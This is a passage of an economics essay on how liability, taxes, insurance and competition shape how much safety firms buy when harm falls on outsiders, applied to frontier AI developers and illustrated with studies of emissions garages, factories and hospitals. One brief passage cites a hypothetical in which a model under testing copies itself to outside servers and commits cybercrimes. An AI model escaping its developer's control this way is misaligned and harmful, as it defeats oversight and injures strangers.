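# Who Pays When Competing Firms Cut Corners on Safety: External Costs and Catastrophic AI Risk

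## What are external costs, and how can a firm be made to pay them?

An external cost, or externality, is harm that an activity does to people who take no part in it and are not compensated for it. Factory smoke is the standard example. The owner earns the profit and the buyers get the goods, while the neighbours clean up the soot. Accidents also produce external costs, though less visibly. A chemical plant that skimps on safety may run for thirty years without an explosion, but throughout that time the people living beside it bear a risk that appears nowhere in the plant's accounts.

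Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, may impose a risk of this kind on a very large number of people. If someone used a model to help build a biological weapon, most of the dead would probably have had no dealings with the company that trained it. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed the harms that a tax on AI might address. They concluded that developers collect the gains from frontier work but leave the costs of a possible catastrophe out of their decisions about release and scaling. That is probably too strong, because a developer that caused a disaster would face lawsuits and lose customers, and its staff could be harmed too. It is more useful to ask what fraction of the expected harm the firm would bear, through any channel. This fraction is the internalized share, or s.

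### Customers and outsiders

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, put 24 kinds of AI risk to 272 experts over three rounds. The panel judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments and other rule-makers. Saeri and colleagues read this as a case of misaligned incentives, which seems right, but it lumps together two groups in rather different positions. A user is a customer. Most of the general public, in any given accident, would be outsiders: people who are neither the firm nor its customers. (Lawyers say "third parties".)

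The economist Steven Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, explained the difference with restaurants and taxis. Suppose the law never makes a restaurant pay for food poisoning. Diners who know how risky each kitchen is will add the expected cost of illness to the price of the meal. A dirty kitchen's cheaper dinners are then no longer a bargain, so the restaurant has to clean up or lose customers. If diners know only the average risk across all restaurants, a clean kitchen can't charge more than a dirty one, and the pressure disappears.

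A pedestrian hit by a taxi is in a worse position than even the uninformed diner, because the pedestrian never bought a ride and so has no business to withdraw. If the law doesn't require payment for the injury, the fare will not reflect it. Employees are more like customers, since workers who know that a job is dangerous can hold out for higher wages.

### Pigou's tax and Coase's reply

The classic case for making the firm pay comes from Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920. Pigou considered situations where one person, while serving a second for money, incidentally harms others who cannot enforce compensation. One of his examples was smoke, which damages buildings and vegetables and makes people spend more on laundry, cleaning and lamps. Another was a landowner who preserves game and lets rabbits overrun a neighbour's fields. Pigou noted that the landowner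 does not pay for this harm unless the neighbour is his tenant, in which case the rent adjusts to allow for the rabbits.

When a contract links the person causing harm to the person harmed, its price can make up for the harm, as when a landlord lowers the rent of a tenant whose land is overrun by the landlord's rabbits. Without such a contract, changing contract terms can't help, because the injured person isn't a party to any of them. Pigou argued that the state could then tax activities that do uncharged harm and pay bounties for those that do unpaid good. He pointed to the special taxes that nearly all countries put on alcohol, and to the British duty on petrol, which paid for the roads that motor cars wore out. Economists now call a tax a Pigouvian tax if it equals the external cost of an activity, so that the firm faces the full cost of what it does.

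Forty years later, Coase (1960) criticized this reasoning in *The Problem of Social Cost*. He argued that stopping A from hurting B also hurts A, so the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. He also argued that the parties could often settle the matter themselves, regardless of the legal rule.

Coase's main example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land. Two steers destroy $3 of crops a year and three destroy $6, so the third steer costs the farmer $3 a year. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, he will keep the third steer only if it earns him more than that. If the law does not make him pay, the farmer will offer him up to $3 a year to get rid of the steer, and he gives up that money if he keeps the steer. The third steer therefore costs the rancher $3 a year in both cases, so the herd is the same size and the law determines only who pays whom.

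This works if bargaining is free, and Coase was clear that it isn't. People have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. He accepted that these costs could be too high for smoke that drifts over a whole city, and that government action might then do better, although he warned that regulation is expensive too and often not worth the expense. So on harms to large numbers of strangers, Coase disagrees with Pigou less than the tone of his article suggests.

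Shavell's later survey, *Liability for Accidents* (2005), lists the usual reasons why no bargain happens. Victims may be too numerous to organize. They may not know in advance who will injure them, as is normal with car accidents, or may not know that they face a risk at all. An AI catastrophe would meet all these conditions. The victims of an engineered pandemic would be whoever caught the disease, and nobody can gather those people beforehand to negotiate with a developer.

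### How much care a firm buys

Shavell's survey also sets out the standard model of what a firm does when it weighs safety against its costs. Care means whatever the firm spends, in money or delay, to make an accident less likely or less severe. Let c be the amount of care, p(c) the chance of an accident once the firm has spent it, and H the harm if the accident happens. The firm picks c to make this sum as small as possible:

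c + s·p(c)·H

Society's bill is c + p(c)·H, which is the same expression with s = 1, because somebody bears the whole harm whether or not the firm does. When s is below 1 the firm buys too little care. (When it is above 1, because courts award more than the harm, for instance, the firm buys too much. Safety spending uses up real resources, so that is a loss as well.)

Writing H as a sum of money requires putting a price on deaths. Policymakers use the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people will pay for small cuts in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to escape a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. About $10 million is the usual round figure in the United States, though it is now a little low. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic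 Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

Now take an imaginary project in which an accident would do $10 billion of harm, the equivalent of 1,000 deaths at the round figure. Let the chance of an accident be

p(c) = 10% × e^(−c/k), with k = $100 million.

With no care, the risk is 10%. Each $69 million spent on care halves it, and $230 million cuts it to 1%. The first dollars therefore reduce the risk the most, as they usually do in safety work.

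How far will the firm go? One more dollar of care lowers the chance of an accident by p/k, which saves the firm s·H·p/k in expected payments. The firm keeps spending until that saving has fallen to one dollar, and at that point the risk it leaves is

p = k/(s·H).

If this comes out at 10% or more, even the first dollar of care doesn't pay for itself, and the firm spends nothing.

| Internalized share (s) | Care the firm buys | Remaining risk | Expected harm | Society's total cost |
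|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $230 million | 1% | $100 million | $330 million |
| 0.5 | $161 million | 2% | $200 million | $361 million |
| 0.2 | $69 million | 5% | $500 million | $569 million |
| 0.1 | $0 | 10% | $1 billion | $1 billion |

Even at s = 1 the firm leaves a 1% risk, and on these numbers it should, since lowering the risk further would cost more than the harm it prevents. The formula reflects Coase's point that preventing harm to one party imposes a cost on another. Each halving of s doubles the remaining risk until care reaches zero at s = 0.1, so a reform that raised the share from 2% to 8% would not make the firm any safer. That last result is partly an artifact of the curve, because real firms usually have a few precautions inexpensive enough to be worth taking at almost any s. The more general result, that a small share of a large harm can leave a firm with very little reason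 to be careful, depends less on the shape of the curve.

The same example shows why outsiders rarely buy safety for themselves. Suppose s is zero and the $10 billion would fall equally on a million people, $10,000 each. With no care, each person faces an expected loss of $1,000. If everyone paid $230, they could fund the full $230 million of care and cut that loss to $100, leaving each person $670 better off. But someone who pays $230 alone lowers the chance of an accident by about two in ten million, which is worth roughly a quarter of a cent to them, so each person does better by leaving the others to pay.

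This model is simplified, and its figures describe no real company. It assumes that the firm cares only about averages, with no extra fear of a ruinous loss, and that outsiders can do nothing to protect themselves. It also leaves out competition, which matters because a firm that spends money on the safety of outsiders takes on a cost that its rivals can avoid. However, Shavell shows that the basic results still hold if care has several dimensions, or if the size of the harm varies and depends on care.

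### How carefully, and how much

A firm decides not only how carefully to do something risky, but also how much of it to do. The amount is called its activity level, such as the number of miles a taxi company drives or the number of powerful models a developer trains and releases. The two main rules of accident law treat activity level very differently.

Under strict liability, a firm must pay for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. If courts set the standard correctly, both rules lead to the same amount of care. In the example, a court applying negligence would require the firm to spend $230 million on safety. A firm that spends that much owes nothing, while a firm that spends less is liable for the whole harm and faces an expected cost of at least $330 million, so the firm chooses to spend the $230 million.

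The remaining 1% risk carries $100 million of expected harm, which a careful firm doesn't pay for under a negligence rule. Suppose the project is worth $250 million to the firm. It will go ahead, although the project costs society $330 million. Under strict liability, the firm would face the full $330 million and drop the project. Similarly, Shavell noted that drivers who are careful enough to escape liability will still go out on a whim, because they don't pay for the extra danger to pedestrians.

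Negligence is also harder for courts to apply. They have to determine how much care the firm should have taken and how much it took, and they can't include precautions they can't observe in the standard. Under strict liability, they only have to measure the harm. That seems like an advantage for a technology where engineers still disagree about what counts as adequate care. Even so, negligence is the dominant rule, and the law mostly reserves strict liability for especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives.

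### Four ways to raise the share

Reputation raises s when customers, staff or investors leave a firm because of what it did to outsiders. Liability raises it when a court orders the firm to pay damages, but only up to what the firm can pay. Insurance can turn an uncertain future judgment into a yearly premium, and it encourages care if the insurer can tell safe firms from dangerous ones and charges the dangerous ones more. A Pigouvian tax on risk would charge the firm for the expected harm whether or not an accident ever happened, so the government would first have to estimate p and H.

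## Why does competition hurt safety most when outsiders bear the harm?

Even without lawsuits or taxes, trade puts some pressure on firms to be safe. Buyers who know the risks, like the diners in Shavell's restaurant example, compare full prices, meaning the market price plus the accident losses they expect to suffer. A firm can then win business by being safer for buyers as well as by being cheaper, but not by protecting outsiders, whose losses aren't part of the full price.

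### One product, two kinds of victim

Suppose each unit of a product costs 10 to make and causes an expected harm of 3, which a safety measure costing 1 would prevent entirely. Competition keeps prices down to cost, so the unsafe version sells for 10 and the safe one for 11.

If the harm falls on buyers who know the risk, the unsafe version costs them 13 once the harm is counted. They buy the safe one, and a firm that skips the measure has to add it or close. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives the example of a chainsaw guard that costs $25 and prevents $100 of accident losses. Informed buyers will pay the extra $25, so manufacturers fit the guard even if no law requires it.

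If the harm falls on outsiders, buyers compare 10 for the unsafe version with 11 for the safe one and choose the unsafe one. A firm that adds the safety measure loses its customers. Each unsafe unit costs society 13, including the harm, which is 2 more than a safe unit would cost.

If the firm has to pay for a fifth of the harm to outsiders, through lawsuits or in some other way, the unsafe version costs it 10.6, which is still less than the 11 it would pay for the safe version. The safe version becomes cheaper once the firm pays for more than a third of the harm.

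| Who bears the 3 of harm | Unsafe version | Safe version | Which one sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed customers | 13 | 11 | Safe |
| Outsiders; firm pays nothing | 10 | 11 | Unsafe |
| Outsiders; firm pays a fifth | 10.6 | 11 | Unsafe |
| Outsiders; firm pays a third | 11 | 11 | Either |
| Outsiders; firm pays everything | 13 | 11 | Safe |

A firm gains from taking a precaution only if its share of the harm exceeds the precaution's cost divided by the harm it prevents. If the chainsaw guard protected bystanders instead of users, a manufacturer would have to bear a quarter of the harm before fitting it made sense. A precaution that prevents a hundred times its cost in harm is worth taking even for a firm that bears only 2% of the harm. A firm that bears a small share therefore keeps the precautions that prevent far more harm than they cost and drops those that prevent only somewhat more.

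*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes two AI accidents that differ in who bears the harm. In the first, a firm uses another firm's coding agent, which puts a bug into a core technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns. The buyer suffers some of the loss and can switch to another supplier. In the second, a model that its developer is still testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes. The victims had bought nothing from the developer, so they could not respond by switching suppliers. Trout works for a company that insures AI, which is more of a reason for caution about the article's proposals than about its account of the theory.

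The line between customers and outsiders is not always clear. In *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, Daughety and Reinganum (2010) mention a smoker whose family breathes the smoke at home. The family didn't buy the cigarettes, but the smoker may well care about them and consider some of the harm to them when deciding what to buy.

Customers can also be in the same position as outsiders, and this is probably the more important case for AI. Someone who pays for a chatbot could die in a pandemic that the chatbot helped to cause. Cancelling the subscription would barely change that person's risk, because the model would still be available to everyone else. Even well-informed buyers therefore have almost no reason to consider the risk of harm on that scale when deciding what to pay.

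### What rivalry adds

A firm that cares only about profit will neglect harm to outsiders even without competition. Suppose it has the whole market and can charge 20. Skipping the safety measure still saves it 1 per unit and loses it no sales. This leaves open what competition adds to the problem.

Competition hurts safety partly by removing the profit a conscientious owner could spend on it. The monopolist earns 10 on each unit and can fit the safety measure for 1. A competitor selling at cost has no profit to spend. Shleifer (2004) made the general version of this argument in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* He assumed that owners value ethical conduct and, as with most things people value, buy more of it when they are richer. When rivals cut costs by behaving badly, prices fall, which reduces the owner's income and the amount of good conduct the owner is willing to pay for.

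Corruption, one of Shleifer's examples, matches the split between customers and outsiders. When an official takes a bribe to lower a firm's taxes, the firm and the official both gain, the public treasury loses, and neither of them has a reason to call the police. Competition spreads this kind of bribery, because a firm that pays its full taxes can't match the prices of one that doesn't. When an official instead demands a bribe for a permit the firm was already entitled to, the bribe raises the firm's costs, so the firm has a reason to complain.

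Shleifer doubted the usual remedies. He thought moral pressure works best on organizations with money to spare, such as Nike, which earns extra profit from its name, or the wealthiest universities. Firms without spare money can agree with the criticism and still be unable to act on it. He was more hopeful about the long run, since competition makes societies richer and richer societies spend more on ethical conduct, both privately and through government. The paper is a short argument from five examples, with no data, and Shleifer noted that conduct people condemn is not always harmful on balance. His argument also depends on owners having a conscience. If they have none, high profits will not lead them to protect outsiders.

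Competition also weakens a firm's reason to act on conscience. A monopolist that adopts the safety measure prevents 3 of harm per unit. If a competitor adopts it and charges 11, its customers go to a rival and outsiders suffer as before, so the sacrifice protects hardly anyone. "If I don't, somebody else will" is therefore close to accurate here, though it is a poor excuse in many other settings. It is less accurate where there are few firms or where buyers have another reason to stay with the careful one.

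Markets may well create trust between people who trade with each other, but that trust does little for outsiders affected by the trade. Eighteenth-century writers mostly viewed markets favorably. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) note that Hume, Montesquieu and Turgot, among others, saw them as creating trust between people with no other connection.

Thin margins can also threaten a firm's survival. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm may fail because of an accident or because its profits are too low. When accidents are the bigger threat, the firm may take even more care than society needs. When low profits are the bigger threat, the firm takes less care because every dollar spent on safety makes failure more likely. Stiffer competition presumably moves firms toward the second situation.

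Competition also increases the number of units sold. Suppose buyers take 30 units minus the price. They take 10 units at the monopoly price of 20, and 20 units at the competitive price of 10. If nobody fits the measure, each unit does 3 in harm to outsiders, so competition doubles the total harm from 30 to 60. Competition is still better for society in this case, because the gains to buyers and sellers minus the harm are 140 under competition and 120 under monopoly. But if the harm were more than 5 per unit, monopoly would be better for society because it sells less.

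Polinsky and Rogerson's *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power* found a similar offset for harm to customers. Buyers who underestimate a danger buy too much, while a firm with market power sells too little. If the market power is large enough, having no liability can be better than holding the firm to a negligence standard. This doesn't justify protecting monopolies, but it does mean that more competition has a downside when the price leaves out some of the harm, and that the downside grows with the harm.

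### Races make delay expensive

Being careful often means taking more time, such as another three months for testing. If a firm with no rivals delays a launch worth $1 billion by three months, it loses about $24 million at an interest rate of 10% a year. Suppose instead that the firm has an equally advanced rival, that the first to launch gets the whole $1 billion, and that the delay cuts the firm's chance of being first from 50% to 40%. The expected loss is then $100 million, about four times as much. Very little of the extra loss is a loss to society, because if the firm doesn't get the $1 billion, its rival does.

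This is like multiplying the firm's cost of care by four in the previous section's formula while society's cost stays the same. If all care took the form of delay, the remaining risk in that section's $10 billion example would also quadruple. It would rise from 1% to 4% for a firm that paid for all the harm, and from 2% to 8% for one that paid for half. Any firm that paid for 40% of the harm or less would take no care at all, whereas without the race only firms that paid for 10% or less would take none.

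These figures depend on the winner taking everything. If the runner-up also makes a good profit, the multiplier is smaller. A delay that applied equally to every firm would remove most of the extra cost, since no firm would lose its place.

Trout argues that an existential race for market share skews frontier developers' research spending. In theory, competition could also increase safety research, because firms that gain an early lead often have reason to invest more, and some of that investment could go to safety. But if other investments do more to secure the lead, safety research can shrink as a share of spending or even in absolute terms. Other investments will usually do more when the harm falls on outsiders, because buyers don't reward a developer for protecting strangers.

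### If firms pay for all the harm

If the law made the firm in the price example pay for the full harm of 3, its unsafe version would cost 13, and a rival selling the safe version at 11 would take all its customers. A monopolist could keep wasting 2 per unit out of its profits, but a competitive firm could not. Competition would then protect outsiders, because it pushes firms harder toward whichever version is cheaper for them, and that depends on how much of the harm they pay for.

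Economists worked this out a long time ago. Trout cites A. Mitchell Polinsky's 1980 article *Strict Liability vs. Negligence in a Market Setting* as an example of the simplest models, in which competition does not push care toward outsiders below the efficient level once firms are liable. Shavell reached the same result for competing taxi drivers under strict liability, whose fares rise to cover the injuries that still happen. (Simple models of this kind have no race in them, so they don't rule out the problem with delay.)

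For harm to customers, the standard theory goes further and implies that courts have almost no role. Daughety and Reinganum model a market where buyers can see how much care a firm takes. If the firm is not liable, buyers subtract the expected harm from what they will pay. If it is liable, it pays damages. Either way, the firm bears both the production cost and the expected harm, so it chooses the level of care that minimizes the total. A monopolist and a competitive firm choose the same level of care and differ only in how much they sell. In this example, s is 1 even before anyone files a lawsuit.

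Polinsky and Shavell relied partly on this reasoning when they argued that the United States should consider cutting back product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for injuries to their customers. They noted that for every dollar victims receive through the system, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal costs. Customers, meanwhile, can punish a dangerous firm on their own:

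- Tylenol's share of its market fell from 35% to 5% in 1982, after seven people died from contaminated capsules.
- Odwalla, a juice maker, lost 90% of its sales in 1996 after an outbreak of E. coli killed one person and made sixty others ill.
- Audi's American sales fell by 69% in the late 1980s after reports that its cars accelerated by themselves.

These cases show how customers react to famous accidents, but they don't show that firms take the right amount of care beforehand. In the Audi case, a government study blamed the drivers, so customers may have punished the firm for a defect that wasn't there. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledged that the market reacts weakly to harm that is small, rare, delayed, hidden or hard to trace. They limited their argument mainly to widely sold products, which journalists and regulators watch closely.

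They did not extend it to outsiders, whom they called strangers. A pizza parlour that gives its customers food poisoning loses business, but one whose delivery drivers hit pedestrians probably doesn't. They also cited Exxon, whose revenue rose from $22.2 billion in the quarter of the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989 to $23.6 billion in the next. That is weak evidence, because an oil company's revenue depends heavily on the price of oil, and two quarters can't show what Exxon would have earned without the spill. The pizza example is more convincing, because most people ordering a pizza don't know how the drivers drive.

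When a product endangers strangers, liability also raises its price, so people buy less of it. People who know that a restaurant is risky will eat there less often even if the price stays the same. But people ordering from a pizza parlour with reckless drivers will cut back only if the price goes up, because the drivers endanger others. Polinsky and Shavell therefore thought the case for lawsuits by strangers was stronger than the case for lawsuits by customers, although both are expensive.

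### Dangers that customers cannot see

The reassuring result about customers holds only if they can see how careful each firm is. When they can't, a firm can't charge more for being careful, as with Shavell's restaurants, and Daughety and Reinganum showed that a firm without liability then takes the minimum care. Buyers expect this and will pay less. In the price example, every firm sells the unsafe version at 10, buyers bear a full price of 13, and a firm offering the safe version at 11 cannot prove that it is safer. Competition doesn't help, and it affects care much as it would if the victims were outsiders.

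However, customers still have a remedy that outsiders lack. The firm can promise to pay for any injury, which gives it a reason to fit the safety measure and buyers a reason to believe it has. It can sell the product with this guarantee for 11 plus the cost of handling claims, which beats an unsafe product with a full price of 13 as long as handling claims costs less than 2. Daughety and Reinganum noted that firms may therefore prefer to be liable, and Shavell pointed out that customers who know they can't judge a risk might insist on a guarantee. An independent tester can serve a similar purpose.

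Outsiders aren't buying anything, so they can't make a guarantee a condition of purchase. A firm that offered the whole public a guarantee would raise its costs without gaining a sale, so someone other than the buyer has to demand it.

### Safety that firms must pay for once, or together

Firms that pay for all the harm they cause may still take too little care, even without a race. In the price example, the safety measure costs 1 per unit, but much safety work is an upfront cost. A carmaker has to develop an airbag before it can install one, and a drug company has to run trials before it sells a pill.

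Daughety and Reinganum (2016), in *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety*, modelled safety as a one-time investment that reduces the harm from every unit sold. A firm keeps investing as long as the saving per unit, multiplied by the number of units it sells, covers the cost, so a firm with more sales has more reason to invest. Suppose a research programme costs 1,000 once and prevents 3 of harm per unit in a market of 600 units. A single firm that pays for all harm would save 1,800 and run the programme. If three equal firms shared the market, each would save only 600, so none would run it, although it would be just as valuable to society.

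When the victims are customers who can tell which products are safer, safety attracts buyers from rivals, which may offset the pressure to cut corners. If the products are close substitutes, firms may even spend too much on safety. Trout points out that safety for outsiders can win business only by lowering a firm's liability costs and so its price, a weaker attraction that disappears if the firm isn't liable. Field studies of competition and pollution have given mixed results, so the theory can't settle how large these effects are.

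A related problem arises when several firms contribute to the same harm. Daughety and Reinganum consider mercury in fish, where the danger rises faster than the total amount a person eats. Suppose each seller pays a share of the harm in proportion to the mercury in its own fish, so that together they pay for all of it. Each still has too little reason to clean up, because the other sellers pay for part of the extra harm its mercury causes. To correct this, a court would have to multiply each seller's payment by 2n/(n + 1), where n is the number of sellers. The multiplier is 1 for a single seller and 1.5 for three, and it approaches 2 as the number of sellers grows. An industry of many small sellers could therefore pay for all the harm and still behave as if it paid for only about half. The victims in this model are the people who eat the fish, but the arithmetic would be the same for factories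 releasing mercury into one river.

Firms have even less reason to fund safety research when their rivals can copy the results. If one of the three firms runs the programme and the other two use the results for free, it spends 1,000 to save itself 600 and its rivals 1,200. It can't raise its price to recover the money, because its rivals now have an equally safe product and no research to pay for. Each firm would therefore rather wait for another to do the research. Trout thinks this describes frontier AI, where safety research has large upfront costs and much of the benefit goes to competitors.

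Keeping the results secret would fix the incentive but make things worse for outsiders, because the two rivals' products would go on doing harm that a known method could prevent. It is better to let the results spread and pay for the research another way. The firms could fund it jointly, or a government could. Trout suggests insurers, who gain from fewer claims regardless of which policyholder does best.

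## What do studies of real industries show?

The cleanest test of the theory would be to add competitors in some places but not in others, in an industry whose accidents hurt both customers and outsiders, and see which kind of harm grew more. None of the studies below has that design. Most cover one kind of harm in one industry, so comparing them means comparing outcomes as different as car inspections and heart attacks. Trout took only a cursory look at field studies, thought they generally fit the theory, and left a thorough review for later.

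The evidence is mixed. Competition seems to have hurt outsiders in car inspections, but most of the evidence on factory pollution suggests the opposite. Hospital patients also did worse under competition, at a time when buyers of their care could not easily judge its quality.

### Car inspections

In New York State, car owners pay private garages to test their cars' emissions. An owner wants the car to pass, even though other people breathe its exhaust. The state sets the price of the test, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere during the study period, so garages can't undercut each other, but they can compete by being lenient. They earn far more from repairs than from tests, and an owner whose car fails is 11% less likely to come back the next year.

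Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests that 11,423 garages carried out from 2007 to 2010. They compared pass rates for cars of the same model, age and mileage in the same area, and found that each extra rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Because only 7% of cars fail, this means that a garage with one more rival passes roughly one in every hundred cars that it should have failed. They estimate that nearby rivals led to at least 39,000 wrong passes over the four years.

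Pass rates might also be higher in areas with many garages because the cars there are in better condition, or because neighbouring garages teach each other tricks. To check this, Bennett and colleagues looked at garages that test only their own organization's vehicles, such as those of the police or a university. These garages have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of neighbours.

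Comparing older and newer cars gives stronger evidence that competition led garages to cheat. The test reads the car's computer. A mechanic can erase the stored faults, but that also resets the computer's self-checks, and a car with too many unfinished checks fails. The state allowed two unfinished checks on models up to 2000 and only one on newer cars, so cheating was much easier on the older ones. An extra rival raised the pass rate of older cars by 0.25 points and made almost no difference to newer ones. It is hard to see why cars in areas with more garages would be in better condition only if they were built before 2001. Newly opened garages, which have few regular customers, also responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones.

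The main doubt is that garages choose where to open, and Bennett and colleagues wrote that for this reason their results are not definitive proof of cause. They also inferred the cheating from pass rates and did not observe it. The size of the effect matters too. Earlier studies of an older tailpipe test, which they cite, estimated that garages wrongly passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. If anything like that was true of the newer test, garages without a rival on the next block were doing most of the cheating. (Owners can drive further than two blocks, of course, so even an isolated garage has some competition.)

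Bennett and colleagues estimated that the extra pollution was equivalent to putting a million more cars on the road, which seems too high. They assumed that every wrongly passed car pollutes 20 times as much as the average car, but only the worst 1% of cars pollute that much. Even under that assumption, the 39,000 wrongly passed cars would pollute as much as about 780,000 average cars. Bennett and colleagues considered their figure conservative because a garage's first rival seems to matter about three times as much as their main estimate implies.

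Inspections may also be a worst case for outsiders, because few products have customers with such a direct interest in the damage. Buyers in the previous section's price example were indifferent to the harm and chose the cheaper product. Drivers with failing cars want the undeserved pass that causes the harm, much like the firms in Shleifer's example that bribe officials to lower their taxes.

Carmakers have cheated on emissions as well. Volkswagen installed software that detected laboratory tests and made the car run more cleanly during them. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes work by Sunil Chopra and co-authors, who used emissions measured outside the laboratory and found more cheating where competition was fiercer. They measured competition by each maker's market share and by the number of similar models a buyer could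 choose instead. However, high emissions on the road are weaker evidence of fraud than a suspicious pattern of passes, because a car can meet the rules in the laboratory without any trick and still pollute more in traffic.

### Factories and power plants

Simon and Prince (2016), in *The effect of competition on toxic pollution releases*, found that more competition went with lower toxic releases from factories. The simple version of the theory predicts the reverse, because toxic waste falls largely on people who don't buy the product. Simon and Prince used five years of data from thousands of facilities in hundreds of industries, and measured competition with the Herfindahl index. The index adds up the squares of the firms' market shares, so it is 100% for a monopoly and 20% for five equal firms. On average, each one-point fall in the index went with a fall of nearly 2% in a facility's toxic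 releases.

The result is per facility, so total pollution could still rise. Suppose an industry goes from four equal firms with one plant each to five. The index falls from 25% to 20%, and on this estimate each plant releases nearly 10% less waste, but the five plants together release about 12% more than the four did. Simon and Prince looked for a rise in total pollution and found no evidence of one. That counts against the theory, but it doesn't show that competition made the air and water cleaner overall.

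Competition also can't explain much of the long-run trend. The median facility released 19,300 pounds of toxic chemicals in 1987 and less than 3,300 in 2007, according to Boston College's *Competition reduces toxic releases*. If releases fall 2% for each one-point drop in the index, a decline that large would require a drop of almost 90 points, roughly the change from a monopoly to a market with many firms. Regulation and better equipment probably caused most of the decline.

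Competition might make an industry cleaner by closing its dirtiest plants. Holladay (2010), in *Are Exporters Mother Nature's Best Friends?*, followed individual plants from 1990 to 2006 and found that competition from imports was associated with the closure of the smallest and most polluting ones. The closures are good for the plants' neighbours, but if imports replaced the lost output, the pollution from making them is not in the data. Competition might also make factories cleaner because they already pay for some of their pollution, through permits, fines and wasted materials. As the previous section explained, competition favours whichever method is cheaper for the firm, so it pushes these factories towards less waste.

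In electricity, a lack of competition seems to have reduced pollution. Mansur's *Do Oligopolists Pollute Less?* studied the market covering Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland, where restructuring in 1999 gave some producers the power to raise prices. Those firms cut their emissions by about 20% compared with other firms and with their own past emissions. New environmental rules took effect in the same year, so we can't attribute the whole fall to market power. Mansur's *Prices vs. Quantities* simulated the same market and found that market power lowered local pollution by about 9%.

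Like the monopolist in the previous section, firms with market power do less harm because they sell less, not because they take more care. Other plants may partly offset even that reduction, because the region's generators traded pollution permits. Mansur found that market power made permits much cheaper, which could let other plants emit more.

The studies of factories and power plants show that more competitors doesn't always mean more pollution. Their results don't strictly contradict each other, since competition could make each plant cleaner in one industry and increase output in another. Unlike the garages, factories usually don't have customers who want them to cheat.

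### English hospitals

Hospital patients in England are customers only in a loose sense, because the National Health Service (NHS) treats them free of charge. From 1991, the government made public hospitals compete for contracts from local health authorities and some family doctors, who received budgets to buy care for their patients. Patients had little say in who bought for them. Buyers could compare prices, but the government did not publish hospitals' death rates until 1999.

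*Does Competition between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?* (Propper, Burgess and Green, 2000) used those death rates once they were available. It covered patients aged 50 or over who were admitted as emergencies with a heart attack between 1995 and 1998 at 202 hospital trusts, the NHS bodies that run public hospitals. On average, 19% died in hospital within 30 days. The paper measured competition using driving times, for example the number of trusts within a 30-minute drive relative to the population. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of competition raised the death rate by about 0.9 percentage points, or roughly three more deaths a year at the average trust, which admitted just over 300 such patients annually.

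The study was a single snapshot, and places with many hospitals tend to be inner cities with poorer and sicker people. Propper and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, local unemployment and the type of hospital, but this may not have removed all of that difference. The death rates were also noisy, and only 29% of the trusts in the best tenth in one year were still there a year later.

Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003), in *Competition and Quality*, dealt with part of this problem by following hospitals from 1991 to 1999. The government promoted competition until 1995, played it down for two years and discouraged it after 1997, so the researchers could compare changes over time as well as differences between places. They again found that competition was associated with worse outcomes for heart-attack patients.

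Propper, Burgess and Green's explanation was that buyers could see prices much more clearly than quality. Competition then makes hospitals more sensitive to price than to quality, and they cut spending that patients would want them to keep. Medical Xpress (2010) quoted researchers who said that hospitals in the 1990s had competed hard on waiting times and neglected the kinds of quality that were harder to measure. Customers could not see the dangers, and the buyer wasn't the person in danger, since a health authority saved money by buying cheap care while its patients took the risk.

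In 2006 the government tried competition again, but this time it fixed prices and let patients choose their hospital. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper compared hospitals with many potential rivals to those with few, before and after the change, and found that competition saved lives this time. The American Economic Association (2016), which gave their article a prize, wrote that a lack of competition among hospitals "can be deadly". The researchers told the press in 2010 that the government should keep control of prices, because free pricing would bring back the problems of the 1990s.

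Fixed prices seem to explain much of the difference between the two periods. A hospital that can't offer a lower price has to attract patients in some other way, and patients want good care. The New York garages also had fixed prices, but they had to attract drivers, who wanted their cars to pass. Together, the two cases come closest to the clean test described at the start. When prices were fixed, competition gave the people choosing more of what they wanted, which helped patients and hurt people breathing exhaust. This is only suggestive, because garages and hospitals differ in so many other ways.

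The hospital result also calls for caution. Someone having a heart attack doesn't shop around, so competition for other patients must have improved the hospital as a whole, perhaps through better management. Pack, in *How increased 'competition' can improve hospitals*, quotes a peer-reviewed study that found that one more rival raised a management quality score by 0.4 standard deviations and survival after emergency heart attacks by 9.7%. Taken literally, that would cut those deaths by about 40% at the death rate of the 1990s, which is hard to believe of a single extra competitor.

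The government also introduced patient choice and fixed prices at about the same time, so a before-and-after comparison can't easily separate their effects. *Does competition between hospitals improve clinical quality?* (Bevan and Skellern, 2011) reviewed the research on both periods and questioned whether it supported the government's plans at the time.

### Airlines

Most victims of airline accidents are passengers or crew. Passengers can't inspect an airline's maintenance, but they hear about crashes, and insurers and regulators watch closely. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, asked whether less profitable airlines are less safe. She compared the accident rates of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 with each airline's operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue) in the previous year.

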